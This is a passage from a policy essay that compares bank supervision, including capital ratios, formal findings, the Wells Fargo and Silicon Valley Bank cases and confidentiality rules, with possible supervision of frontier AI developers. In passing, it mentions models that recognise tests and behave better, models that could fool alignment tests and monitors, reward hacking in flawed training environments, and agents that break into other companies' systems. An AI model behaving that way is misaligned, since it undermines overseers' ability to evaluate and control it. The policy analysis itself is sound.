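The sums insured are still small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That would pay for 0.1 percent of a $300 billion disaster. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers evidently do not think they can price the risk, and they have no more data on AI catastrophes than supervisors do.

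A law could force AI developers to share the cost of damage. Owners of American nuclear plants together cover about $16 billion of damage from an accident. A similar arrangement for AI could compensate the victims of a cyberattack, but it could not recover stolen model weights.

The next table shows which jobs of a bank ratio each candidate could do today.

| Measure | Track one developer | Compare developers | Trigger action | Absorb a loss |
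|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poorly, as methods improve | Poorly | A first review | No |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | Only on shared texts | Early testing | No |
| Capability index | Yes | Roughly | Further testing | No |
| Task length | Roughly | Only if far apart | Further testing | No |
| Novice uplift | Too slowly | In the same trial | Safeguards against one misuse | No |
| Alignment score | If the test stays the same | Not yet | An investigation | No |
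| Incident rate | If detection stays the same | With common definitions | An examination | No |
| Probability of catastrophe | Poorly | No | No | No |
| Insurance or reserves | Poorly | Weakly, through premiums | Action if cover lapses | In part |

### Why the measures fall short

Banks lose money on loans in every recession, so modelers can compare predicted losses with actual ones. AI developers have no record of large losses that could be used to calibrate a formula. Suppose one formula puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which is right, because even under the second formula there is about a 90 percent chance of that happening.

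A bank's loan losses appear in its own accounts, but the harm from AI falls mostly on outsiders, and a developer may never learn that criminals used its model. A supervisor would have to gather reports from victims and the police, and many of those reports would not show whether AI was involved.

An AI supervisor also has no buffer like a bank's capital to make up for poor measurement. It could leave a margin for error by requiring strong safeguards well before tests show that a model is dangerous. This would allow more time to respond, but it would not pay for the damage or reverse it if the safeguards failed.

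AI models also soon solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark. If one model solves 198 of 200 tasks, a much better model can solve only two more. Evaluators then need harder tasks, and supervisors can't directly compare the new scores with the old ones. A legal minimum based on the old benchmark would become useless, whereas a 4.5 percent capital minimum for banks can stay in force for many years.

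Finally, models may recognize a test and behave better than they otherwise would. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. Some banks similarly shrink their balance sheets on reporting dates, and regulators can respond by asking for daily averages. An AI supervisor could sample a model's ordinary work in the same way. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic, so the supervisor would still need to test for catastrophic behavior.

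### Two developers with the same score

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that scores 180 on the capability index and can complete 40-hour tasks. The developers differ in who uses their models and how they control them.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outside users | 100 million members of the public | 500,000 employees of vetted companies |
| Dangerous requests blocked | 99% | 90% |
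| AI actions on the developer's own systems that nobody reviews | 1 million a year | 1 billion a year |

If one user in a million makes a seriously dangerous request each week, A receives 5,200 such requests a year and lets 52 through. B receives 26 and lets 2.6 through. A gives dangerous help 20 times as often as B because it has far more users, even though its safeguards do better in tests.

If each of those failures has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly risk from misuse is 0.52 percent at A and 0.026 percent at B. The remaining risk comes from unreviewed actions that the models take inside each company, and nobody knows how dangerous one such action is.

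| Assumed chance of catastrophe per unreviewed action | Total yearly risk at A | Total yearly risk at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.52% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.52% | 1.03% |

Under the lower assumption, A is four times as dangerous as B, but under the higher one, B is twice as dangerous as A. A supervisor could not determine from any experiment or record which assumption is closer to the truth. A and B have equal capability scores, but A looks safer on the safeguard test and B looks safer on the number of users. Supervisors can add up a bank's losses in dollars, but blocked requests and unreviewed actions have no common unit.

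Without deciding which company was worse, the supervisor could still tell A to block more dangerous requests and B to review more of what its agents do. But it would find it much harder to justify charging B a higher fee or delaying only B's next model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

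Before 2,000 employees start using an AI model, its developer's main claim might be that the model will not cause a catastrophe inside the company. The developer could argue that the model is too weak to escape its restrictions, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could shut it down within minutes. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes arguments that a model cannot cause a catastrophe from arguments that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause one. The argument that a model is too weak is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve.

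A safety case can deal with the differences between A and B because it concerns a particular model in a particular setting, but it doesn't produce a reliable number. If a case depends on five independent claims and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only 77 percent. In practice the claims are seldom independent, because a model that could fool the alignment tests might also fool the monitors.

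A bad safety case can also make people complacent. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had treated the exercise as paperwork.

Reviewers therefore need enough access to challenge the argument. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. An official supervisor could demand such evidence rather than depend on the company's willingness to share it.

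### Kaplan's proposal to combine measures

Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is a definite number, but they show that it could still be gamed. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want them to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities that a developer has hidden.

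Kaplan thinks gaming a measure based on pretraining loss would cost developers almost nothing. A company could change the final phase of pretraining so that the loss looked worse, then recover the model's ability through reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

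Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic believes flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites alignment scores, which improved from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 as pretraining grew stronger. However, this evidence covers only four models from one company, and the model that scored best was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

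Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: general capability after training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how much people remain involved. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait for a period after training a new model before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related measures of AI-led research, oversight of agents and the allocation of compute.

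This is a better plan than a limit on loss alone, because it covers some of what separates A from B. Bank regulators likewise use several ratios because each misses something. But Kaplan's measures have no agreed danger levels to match the legal minimums for banks' ratios. Kaplan's measures can also move at different speeds. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the capability index had not sped up nearly as much. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes several possible limits, including caps on capability, as imperfect proxies for risk.

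A supervisor would do better to attach a separate action to each measure than to combine them into one score. For example, if a new internal model scored five points above its predecessor on the index, the developer might have to wait for evaluators to test it before using it in research. The five-point threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but crossing it would only trigger a test, so it would not have to be proof that the model was dangerous. The supervisor should also repeat some of the measurements itself, because Kaplan and Pachocki both work for companies that the limits would bind.

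### Whether supervision without numbers is only opinion

Critics of discretionary supervision argue that without agreed measures, officials can rely only on their opinions. Two examiners might disagree about which of two companies is more dangerous. Neither company could know in advance what would satisfy the supervisor, and a court would struggle to tell an honest judgment from a political favor.

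Bennett accepts that AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to value-at-risk in finance or the probability of core damage in nuclear power. He thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. Legislators who do not know the right number will probably write the wrong one into law, and companies will then design their models to meet it, whereas a supervisor can change its approach as it learns more.

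Operational risk at banks is a good test of the two positions, because regulators spent years trying to measure it and gave up on banks' own models. Examiners could still usefully ask factual questions, such as whether a bank had restored its payment system from a backup or whether former employees could still log in. This supports Bennett, and an AI supervisor could likewise find out whether a test environment has a route to the internet without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

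The critics can point to Wells Fargo. In a 2017 review of its own work, the OCC found that its examiners had asked a senior executive in January 2010 about some 700 whistleblower complaints, many about the pressure to sell. The examiners had the discretion to act, but the OCC found no sign that they had pursued the matter properly. A low capital ratio would have forced them to act, but there was no legal threshold for complaints. The bank's fake accounts became a national scandal only in 2016.

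Banks also dispute judgments about controls in ways they cannot dispute a capital shortfall. In 2024 the Federal Reserve considered about two-thirds of large banks unsatisfactory in some respect, mostly because of governance and controls, although most of them met its expectations for capital and liquidity. Bowman saw this as a sign that examiners were focusing on the wrong things. It could also mean that many well-capitalized banks had poor controls, and supervisors have no ratio that would show which view is right.

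Bennett is right that a lack of risk measures is a worse problem for fixed rules than for supervisors, but it is a problem for both. An AI supervisor would therefore need some fixed requirements for things it can observe. For example, it could require a developer to shut down any internal model within ten minutes during an unannounced drill, and to suspend the model's access to company systems if the shutdown took longer. If a shutdown took 40 minutes, the supervisor would have to act, and a court could verify how long it took.

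## Findings, ratings and penalties

If examiners watch a bank try to restore twenty backups of its payment system and three attempts fail, the Federal Reserve can respond with anything from a suggestion the bank is free to ignore to a public order restricting its business.

### From a suggestion to an order

The mildest response is a nonbinding observation. If the bank keeps other copies of the three backups, an examiner might suggest testing them more often, and the bank could decline. In 2013 the Federal Reserve told examiners to stop making observations, but Guynn and Williams brought them back in April 2026 for shortcomings too small to justify a formal finding.

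A Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) is a formal finding of a problem that the bank must fix within a reasonable time. A Matter Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIA) gives the bank much less time. The Federal Reserve's 2013 guidance reserves MRIAs for problems that could seriously threaten a bank's safety and soundness, significant violations of law, and old criticisms the bank has neglected. If a bank promised to repair its backups by June and had done nothing by September, an MRA could become an MRIA even though the backups were no worse.

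Neither kind of finding carries a fine. Banks comply mainly because the Federal Reserve can lower their ratings, refuse them permission to expand or take enforcement action. An informal enforcement action is usually a private written agreement. Formal actions include cease-and-desist orders, orders removing executives or banning them from banking, and fines, which can reach about $2.5 million a day for the worst knowing violations. The Federal Reserve generally has to publish formal actions. A bank can demand a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal to a federal court, but most banks settle.

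### What a poor rating costs

The Federal Reserve rates a banking group separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using four grades: "broadly meets expectations," "conditionally meets expectations," "deficient-1" and "deficient-2." It gives no overall grade, but the three ratings determine whether the group counts as "well managed."

A group that loses this status generally needs permission before entering a new kind of financial business or buying a company in one. If it does not fix its problems within 180 days, the Federal Reserve can extend the deadline or, as a last resort, make it sell its bank. Regulators also consider ratings when deciding whether to approve a merger.

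Until January 2026, a group lost its "well managed" status if it had a single deficient-1 rating. It can now keep the status with one deficient-1 rating if its other two ratings are satisfactory. The Federal Reserve says the change is meant to better identify well-managed firms. A bank with plenty of capital and cash but a deficient-1 rating for governance and controls can now expand freely, which it could not do under the old rule.

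Letting a bank's strengths offset its weaknesses makes some sense, because capital can absorb losses that poor controls cause. An AI developer's strengths do not offset its weaknesses in the same way. Excellent protection against theft of model weights would not help if staff could not shut down a misbehaving model. If AI developers were rated, one deficient rating should be enough for the supervisor to restrict the part of the business it concerned.

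### The European Central Bank's yearly review

The ECB examines each large bank through a yearly Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). The joint supervisory team scores the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, and its risks to capital and to liquidity, each separately, and then gives an overall score. Scores run from 1 (lowest risk) to 4 (highest).

After the review, the ECB can set a bank-specific capital requirement on top of the minimum for all banks. Suppose it sets this requirement at 2 percent for a bank with €60 billion of risk-weighted assets. The bank needs another €1.2 billion of capital, of which at least 56.25 percent, or €675 million, must be common equity. It can meet the rest with cheaper instruments, such as certain long-term bonds. The ECB also recommends a further, non-binding cushion based on stress test results. A bank whose capital falls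 below that level can expect closer attention.

In Europe, a worse overall score generally means a higher capital requirement, so poor governance can cost a bank money before causing a loss. In the United States, formulas and the stress test determine most of a large bank's extra capital requirement, and a poor governance rating does not automatically raise it.

The ECB can also order a bank to change its practices, limit its business or stop paying dividends, and it can penalize the bank for each day it fails to comply. In November 2025 it announced penalties of €187,650 against the Spanish bank Abanca for being late to assess its climate risks. That sum was tiny for a bank of Abanca's size, and the publicity may have done it more harm.

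An AI supervisor could demand a wider margin of safety to make up for weak controls, though it could not demand extra capital as a bank supervisor can. For example, a developer that normally had to review 5 percent of its agents' actions might have to review 20 percent until its access controls improved. The extra reviews would cost the developer money every day, and unlike extra capital, they might also prevent the harm that weak controls allow.

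### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and controls. The bank also said it would replace four directors that year. It could still make loans and take deposits, but to expand one business it had to shrink another.

Wells Fargo had ample capital throughout, so the order shows that a supervisor can restrict a financially healthy firm because of how its managers run it. Unlike a one-time fine, the growth limit cost the bank more the longer it took to fix its problems, but the fixes still took more than seven years. By the time the Federal Reserve lifted the limit on June 3, 2025, JPMorgan Chase's assets had grown from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion.

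The equivalent for an AI developer might be a limit on the compute it uses for training or for running models internally. A rival that started with the same compute and doubled it every year would have about 40 percent more than the capped developer after six months and four times as much after two years. Even a limit lasting a few months would therefore be a strong threat. But the developer's existing models would still be running behind the same weak safeguards, so the supervisor would also have to restrict what those models could access.

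### The higher standard for findings

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to prioritize deficiencies that could materially affect a bank's finances over faults in procedures and paperwork. The April 2026 update from Guynn and Williams turned this priority into a test for issuing an MRA or MRIA on safety-and-soundness grounds. The deficiency must either have already significantly harmed the bank's financial condition or create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank does not fix it in time.

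The standard for an enforcement action over an unsafe practice is higher. Both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal," which means substantially higher than normal or significant. The memo doesn't quantify these terms, but it gives two examples of harm that would clearly be significant: a sudden outflow of a significant amount of cash, and a loss that would leave the bank less than well capitalized, even if the loss shows up only when the bank values its assets at market prices. For the earlier example bank, with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital, a loss of $3.2 billion would be enough, because its leverage ratio would fall below 5 percent. A $50 million loss from a failed backup would be far too small.

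Wells Fargo's growth limit might not have met the new standard, because the $3 billion the bank agreed to pay in 2020 equaled about 1.4 percent of its equity at the end of 2017. However, the financial-harm test applies only to findings about safety and soundness. Examiners can still act on violations of law, such as opening accounts without customers' permission. The vice chair for supervision can also grant exceptions.

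In Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, two lawyers who advise banks welcome the change. They connect it to a definition of unsafe practices that informed a 1966 banking law. John Horne, then the chief regulator of savings institutions, had defined them as imprudent conduct that could lead to abnormal risk or loss for the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that insured deposits. The 2026 test mentions only the bank's own financial condition, and this narrower scope matters for AI.

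Under the new principles, examiners also rely more on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that a problem has been fixed, and they can no longer wait to see whether the fix lasts. They must close the finding promptly and issue a new one if the problem returns. That would be risky at an AI developer, where a fix may work on one model and fail on its successor a few weeks later. An AI supervisor could instead keep a finding open until the next model passes the same test.

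Bank examiners must now describe a deficiency clearly enough that a typical bank employee could tell what is wrong and what a satisfactory state would look like. This change would suit AI without adjustment. "Improve oversight of agents" would be too vague, but "No agent may use a password for an outside system unless a named employee has approved it" would meet the requirement.

### Bowman's reasons and her critics' reasons

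Bowman's main evidence is Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors cited 54 matters requiring attention before it failed. According to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026), many of these concerned processes, such as how the bank measured interest rate risk. Between 2019 and the bank's failure in March 2023, supervisors never required it to shorten the maturity of its bonds. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, Bowman concludes that more findings do not improve supervision. A bank's managers can deal with only so many criticisms at once, and they cannot tell from a long list which problem could destroy the bank.

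Banks also see the change as a matter of fairness. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine argue that the Federal Reserve could once force banks into burdensome settlements over minor process errors just by threatening to call a practice unsafe. Bowman denies that the new approach ignores nonfinancial risk. In a speech quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision*, she promised that examiners would continue to issue findings about it "where appropriate."

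Her predecessor, Michael Barr, thinks examiners will now find it harder to act before risks build up. He also warns that cutting supervisory staff by about 30 percent will slow examiners' responses and lead to fewer findings (Rugaber and Sweet, 2025, *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision*). Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, instead blames the Federal Reserve's own Board for decisions that made Silicon Valley Bank's failure possible.

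Silicon Valley Bank's history partly supports both sides. By late 2022 its unrealized losses almost equaled its equity, so a finding would easily have met the new test. But the best time to act was before the losses appeared. In June 2021 most Federal Reserve policymakers did not expect to raise interest rates before 2023. An examiner that summer would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm, but could already have seen that the bank measured its interest rate risk badly. Findings about processes can be trivial, but they are sometimes the only findings an examiner can support early enough.

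The first of two outside reviews in 2026 of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but that examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act and be wrong (Once, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, 2026). The second blamed divided authority between the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks for leaving those weaknesses unfixed (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

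If examiners are that cautious, a higher standard of proof could make them more so, especially since the new principles encourage banks to report supervisors who break them. The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to tell its supervision leaders every month about any matter on which the teams were unsure whether to act. An AI supervisor should copy this rule, because its examiners would be unsure much more often.

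### A healthy developer with weak safeguards

Suppose an AI developer has $60 billion in cash and little debt. Its coding agents can reach the internet and use the company's passwords, its monitors check only 1 percent of agent sessions, and staff took 40 minutes to shut down a model in the last drill. Examiners estimate a 5 percent chance each year that the agents will break into other companies' systems and do $10 billion of damage. They expect the developer to pay $1 billion of that through lawsuits and fines.

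The Federal Reserve's test would count only the $1 billion the developer would pay, because the other $9 billion of damage would fall on outsiders. The $1 billion is less than 2 percent of the developer's cash, and paying it would not threaten the company or cause a run. The examiners could therefore make a nonbinding observation, but they could not issue an MRA.

Stronger liability would help only a little. If courts made the developer pay the full $10 billion, it would lose a sixth of its cash and remain solvent. The test would also treat developers unequally. A startup with the same agents, the same safeguards and $1.5 billion in cash would lose two-thirds of its money to a $1 billion bill, which would probably count as significant harm. The startup could therefore receive a formal finding when its richer competitor received only a suggestion for the same danger.

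The clearest way around the problem is to base the finding on a violation of law, which is a separate ground. If the ten-minute shutdown rule suggested earlier were law, the 40-minute drill would justify a finding regardless of the company's finances. But legislators cannot foresee every weakness, so the supervisor would also need a general standard.

### A standard based on harm to the public

A public version of the test could allow examiners to make a finding when a deficiency would create a significant probability of significant harm to people outside the company. Examiners would need evidence about several things the bank test does not cover.

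| Question | Evidence | Result at the example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the weakness exist? | Access lists, session logs and an unannounced drill | Agents can use passwords; shutdown takes 40 minutes |
| Could a model exploit it? | A test against copies of real systems, with no route to the internet | An agent breaks into the copies |
| How often might it happen? | Recorded attempts, adjusted for sessions nobody checked | Two recorded attempts a month, so perhaps 200 in all |
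| How bad would it be? | Victims' costs in earlier break-ins | About $10 billion in a serious case |

Examiners could establish the first two answers fairly firmly, but the third is much weaker. If the developer's agents make 2,400 attempts a year and one in 50,000 leads to a serious break-in, the yearly chance of one is about 5 percent. At one in 500,000, the chance is about 0.5 percent, and at one in 5,000, it is almost 40 percent. No company has enough experience of serious break-ins to show which rate is right.

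The Federal Reserve's principles offer a partial solution, because examiners need only sufficient evidence that their estimate of probability and harm is plausible, not an exact estimate. An AI supervisor could adopt the same rule and require more evidence for more burdensome demands. A plausible estimate might justify an order to check more sessions, but not a one-year ban on the model.

The supervisor would also need incident reports from every developer, since one company would have too few records to show how often attempts succeed. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, perhaps partly because it is unclear what the duty covers. A law should define reportable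 incidents to include near misses, because examiners would rely most on reports of near misses.

Rare catastrophes need a different formula. A weakness with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, twice that of the break-ins above, but few people would call 0.1 percent a significant probability. The standard could instead multiply probability by harm, so that a worse outcome would justify a finding at a lower probability. But an official could then justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. To prevent this, the supervisor should have to show by experiment that the model can carry out the main steps of the disaster, even if nobody can say how likely it is to do so.

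### Powers over a model

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes the four powers that Wills proposes over the deployment of a frontier model:

- **Delay.** The supervisor could hold up a release for a month while evaluators finish testing the model's ability to help with biological weapons.
- **Modify.** It could let the release go ahead only after the developer took away the model's access to certain tools.
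- **Prohibit.** It could forbid a release if no available safeguard were good enough.
- **Reverse.** It could make the developer withdraw a model that people already used.

Reversing a deployment would be the hardest of these to use. If hospitals and businesses had built their software around a model, withdrawing it suddenly might do more harm than leaving it running for another week. A short delay before release usually does less harm, which gives the supervisor a reason to decide early. Fines would matter less, since even $2.5 million a day for a hundred days would cost the example developer only $250 million.

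"Deployment" would have to include use inside the company. Otherwise the supervisor could stop a developer from selling a model but not from connecting it to the company's own code.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much power an outside evaluator should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a testing system, modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment. A supervisor without that power would resemble a bank examiner who could make observations but never issue a matter requiring attention (MRA).

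### Discretion and the rule of law

One objection to these powers is that they may conflict with the rule of law. People and companies should be able to know in advance what the law requires, officials should treat similar cases alike, and someone independent should be able to correct officials' mistakes. An official who can delay a product because of a private judgment about risk may violate all three principles. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the best bank supervision rests on clear rules and a disciplined focus on material risks.

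Bad motives are also hard to detect when officials use their discretion without stating reasons. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, wondered whether the White House had security reasons for keeping Europeans from securing their systems or was trying to punish them. He accepts that reviewing the largest models before release could be good if the review follows formal procedures that are difficult to abuse.

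Wills replies that discretion lets supervisors begin with informal guidance and escalate only if they need to, so most of their decisions would do a company little damage. That is true up to a point, but a company is never entirely free to ignore advice from a supervisor who can stop a product launch. It may follow bad advice rather than risk a delay, and no court will review that advice.

Another answer is to give officials less discretion. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes a binding safety standard and an independent audit before each deployment. Models that failed could not be released. Companies could then know the requirement in advance, and a president would find it harder to single out one company for punishment. But a precise standard may be hard to write. Schuett and colleagues point out that many AI safety practices are still at an early stage. A vague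 standard such as "acceptable risk" would move the discretion from the supervisor to the auditor.

Appeals can correct some mistakes, but not if companies are afraid to use them. American banks can appeal findings and ratings within the agency that issued them. The banking-law scholar Julie Andersen Hill found in a 2015 study that they seldom did so and seldom won. One likely reason banks seldom appeal is that the same supervisor will still oversee them afterwards.

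Judges can review a supervisor's decision without making the decision themselves. Six French banking groups asked the ECB to leave certain government-backed savings deposits out of their leverage ratios, and the ECB refused. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the refusals, partly because the ECB had not looked closely enough at how those deposits worked, but it did not decide how much capital the banks needed. A court could similarly review whether an AI supervisor had tested a model before banning it, without deciding whether the model was safe.

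The French case took about two years, while a frontier model may have a successor within ten weeks, so a developer that won in court after two years would gain very little. An order delaying a release should therefore expire after perhaps 30 days unless the supervisor persuades a judge to extend it. The supervisor should also have to give the company written reasons on the first day, naming the deficiency, the evidence and the change that would end the delay.

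## Confidentiality and the security of what supervisors see

Supervisors' ratings of banks are one kind of confidential supervisory information. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* explains that American law bars banks from disclosing their ratings except in very limited circumstances, so a bank that thinks its rating is unfair cannot take its complaint to a newspaper.

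### Who owns the information and who may share it

The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) defines confidential supervisory information as nonpublic information that officials create or obtain while supervising or investigating a firm, and anything derived from it. Examination reports and letters about findings are typical examples. They remain the Federal Reserve's property even when the bank has a copy. If the bank wrote a document for its own business, the examiner's copy is confidential, but the bank's copy is confidential only if it repeats something the examiners said.

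A bank may show the information to its own staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and to contractors who need it for their work and have agreed in writing to protect it. Almost anyone else who wants to see it must persuade the Federal Reserve's general counsel that they have a "substantial need" for it that outweighs the reasons for keeping it secret.

Banks and their employees can face criminal penalties for unauthorized sharing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had worked at the New York Fed got confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of government property and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

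American regulators are now loosening these rules. Under an August 2026 proposal, the OCC (2026) would claim ownership only of information it holds. It would also stop citing the theft law, partly because recent court decisions make such prosecutions doubtful. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) notes that the FDIC and the OCC would both let a bank show supervisors' findings about it to a few possible merger partners without asking first. The Federal Reserve is reviewing its own rules.

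### Keeping documents out of court

The bank examination privilege lets a supervisor resist handing over evidence in a lawsuit. It protects examiners' opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and a judge can override it if the need for the evidence is strong enough. Shareholders suing over bad loans can therefore get the loan records, but usually not the examiners' views of them.

A bank also has the ordinary attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice. A company that shows its lawyer's memo to an outsider normally loses this protection, and anyone suing the company can then demand the memo. Congress made an exception for banks in 2006, so a bank that gives a privileged document to its supervisor can still withhold it from everyone else.

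AI developers have no such exception. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to create one for documents that one side in a lawsuit had given to prosecutors. If a developer in San Francisco gave a supervisor its lawyer's memo about a cyberattack by one of its models, the victims' lawyers could probably get the memo too. Congress should extend the bank exception to AI developers, though a supervisor would usually learn more from the model's logs than from legal advice. Even with the exception, banks are reluctant to share privileged material, and SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only*, which summarizes a paper by financial trade groups, recommends blacking it out.

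### Candor and bank runs

The OCC argues that banks would be less open with examiners, and examiners less willing to criticize, if either expected their words to become public. Lying to an examiner is a crime, so secrecy probably matters most for what a bank volunteers. For example, a risk manager might admit that a new trading system worries her when no examiner would have known to ask about it. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders have no access to these conversations.

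The other reason for confidentiality is the fear of bank runs. The bank in the earlier example has $30 billion of uninsured business deposits and only $20 billion of cash and Treasury bonds. Suppose examiners send it a letter saying it has no workable plan for a large withdrawal. The managers could write one in a few months, but if a newspaper printed the letter, a run could start before the plan was ready.

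Some historical evidence supports this fear. In 1932 the clerk of the House of Representatives began publishing the names of banks that had borrowed from a federal rescue lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The economist Sriya Anbil found that the banks on the list lost 5 to 7 percent more of their deposits than similar banks whose loans stayed secret.

But bad news does not always cause a run. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve announced that ten of the 19 largest American banking groups needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Depositors stayed, probably because the Treasury had promised to provide any capital that investors would not.

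### What the public can see

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the supervisor. If a bank stays healthy, they cannot tell whether its examiners were skillful, lucky or needlessly strict. The OCC concedes that its current rules limit the public's access to information needed to understand how it supervises banks. Secrecy can also make it hard for banks to complain about unfair treatment. Dinsmore's *FDIC Moves to Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* reports that Senator Bill Hagerty wants regulators to let banks share confidential supervisory information in confidence with members of Congress.

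Regulators publish some of their work. The Federal Reserve releases each large bank's stress test results, its formal enforcement actions, and aggregate figures such as the share of large banks with satisfactory ratings. The ECB publishes most banks' individual capital requirements, which partly reveal its opinion of each bank.

Since December 2025 the Federal Reserve has also published the manuals its staff use to supervise the largest banks, with confidential passages blacked out. Starling Insights notes that these manuals were traditionally confidential. Outsiders can learn from them the deadline for sending a results letter, but not whether a particular letter was late or wrong. The Federal Reserve published its letters to Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank failed.

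The OCC's proposal would let people request supervisory records after 25 years. The same rule would be almost useless as a check on an AI supervisor, because the public could not read an examination of a 2026 model until 2051.

### How much secrecy AI supervision needs

A bank run can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, but AI developers have no depositors who could start one. Customers might leave and investors might sell their shares after a bad finding, though neither would make the developer's models more dangerous.

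The argument about candor also applies to AI. If an engineer admits that the company rushed a safety test, people who later sue the company may use the admission as evidence. A supervisor would also see trade secrets, such as training methods that a rival could copy.

Publishing some findings would help attackers. If examiners discover a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, anyone who reads the prompt can use it. A report that a company's weights are poorly guarded could attract thieves. This danger usually ends when the developer fixes the problem, so it justifies delaying publication but not permanent secrecy. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

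An AI supervisor could use different rules for different kinds of information.

| Information | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision to delay or allow a release | Everyone | The same day, with a summary of the reasons |
| A finding that a safeguard failed | Developer and supervisor | After the repair or after 90 days, without details that would help an attacker |
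| Prompts and methods that defeated a safeguard | Named examiners and the developer's security staff | Only when they no longer work on any widely used model |
| What employees told examiners | Examiners | In summary, without names |
| Weights and training code | Examiners, on the developer's machines | Never, unless the developer releases them |

The 90-day limit should apply even if the developer has not fixed the safeguard. Otherwise a developer could keep a finding secret by not fixing the problem.

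Developers already publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on how a new model performed in tests. Some disclosures are unflattering, such as the signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being tested. But the developer chooses most of the tests and writes the report itself. California's law also allows a developer to black out trade secrets and security details in the documents it must publish, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

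A supervisor could read the full version of a developer's model card, compare it with the test records, and, without exposing any secrets, announce whether the published version was accurate. If a developer had run a biology test four times and reported only the best result, the supervisor could say that the card left out three worse results and still keep the test questions confidential.

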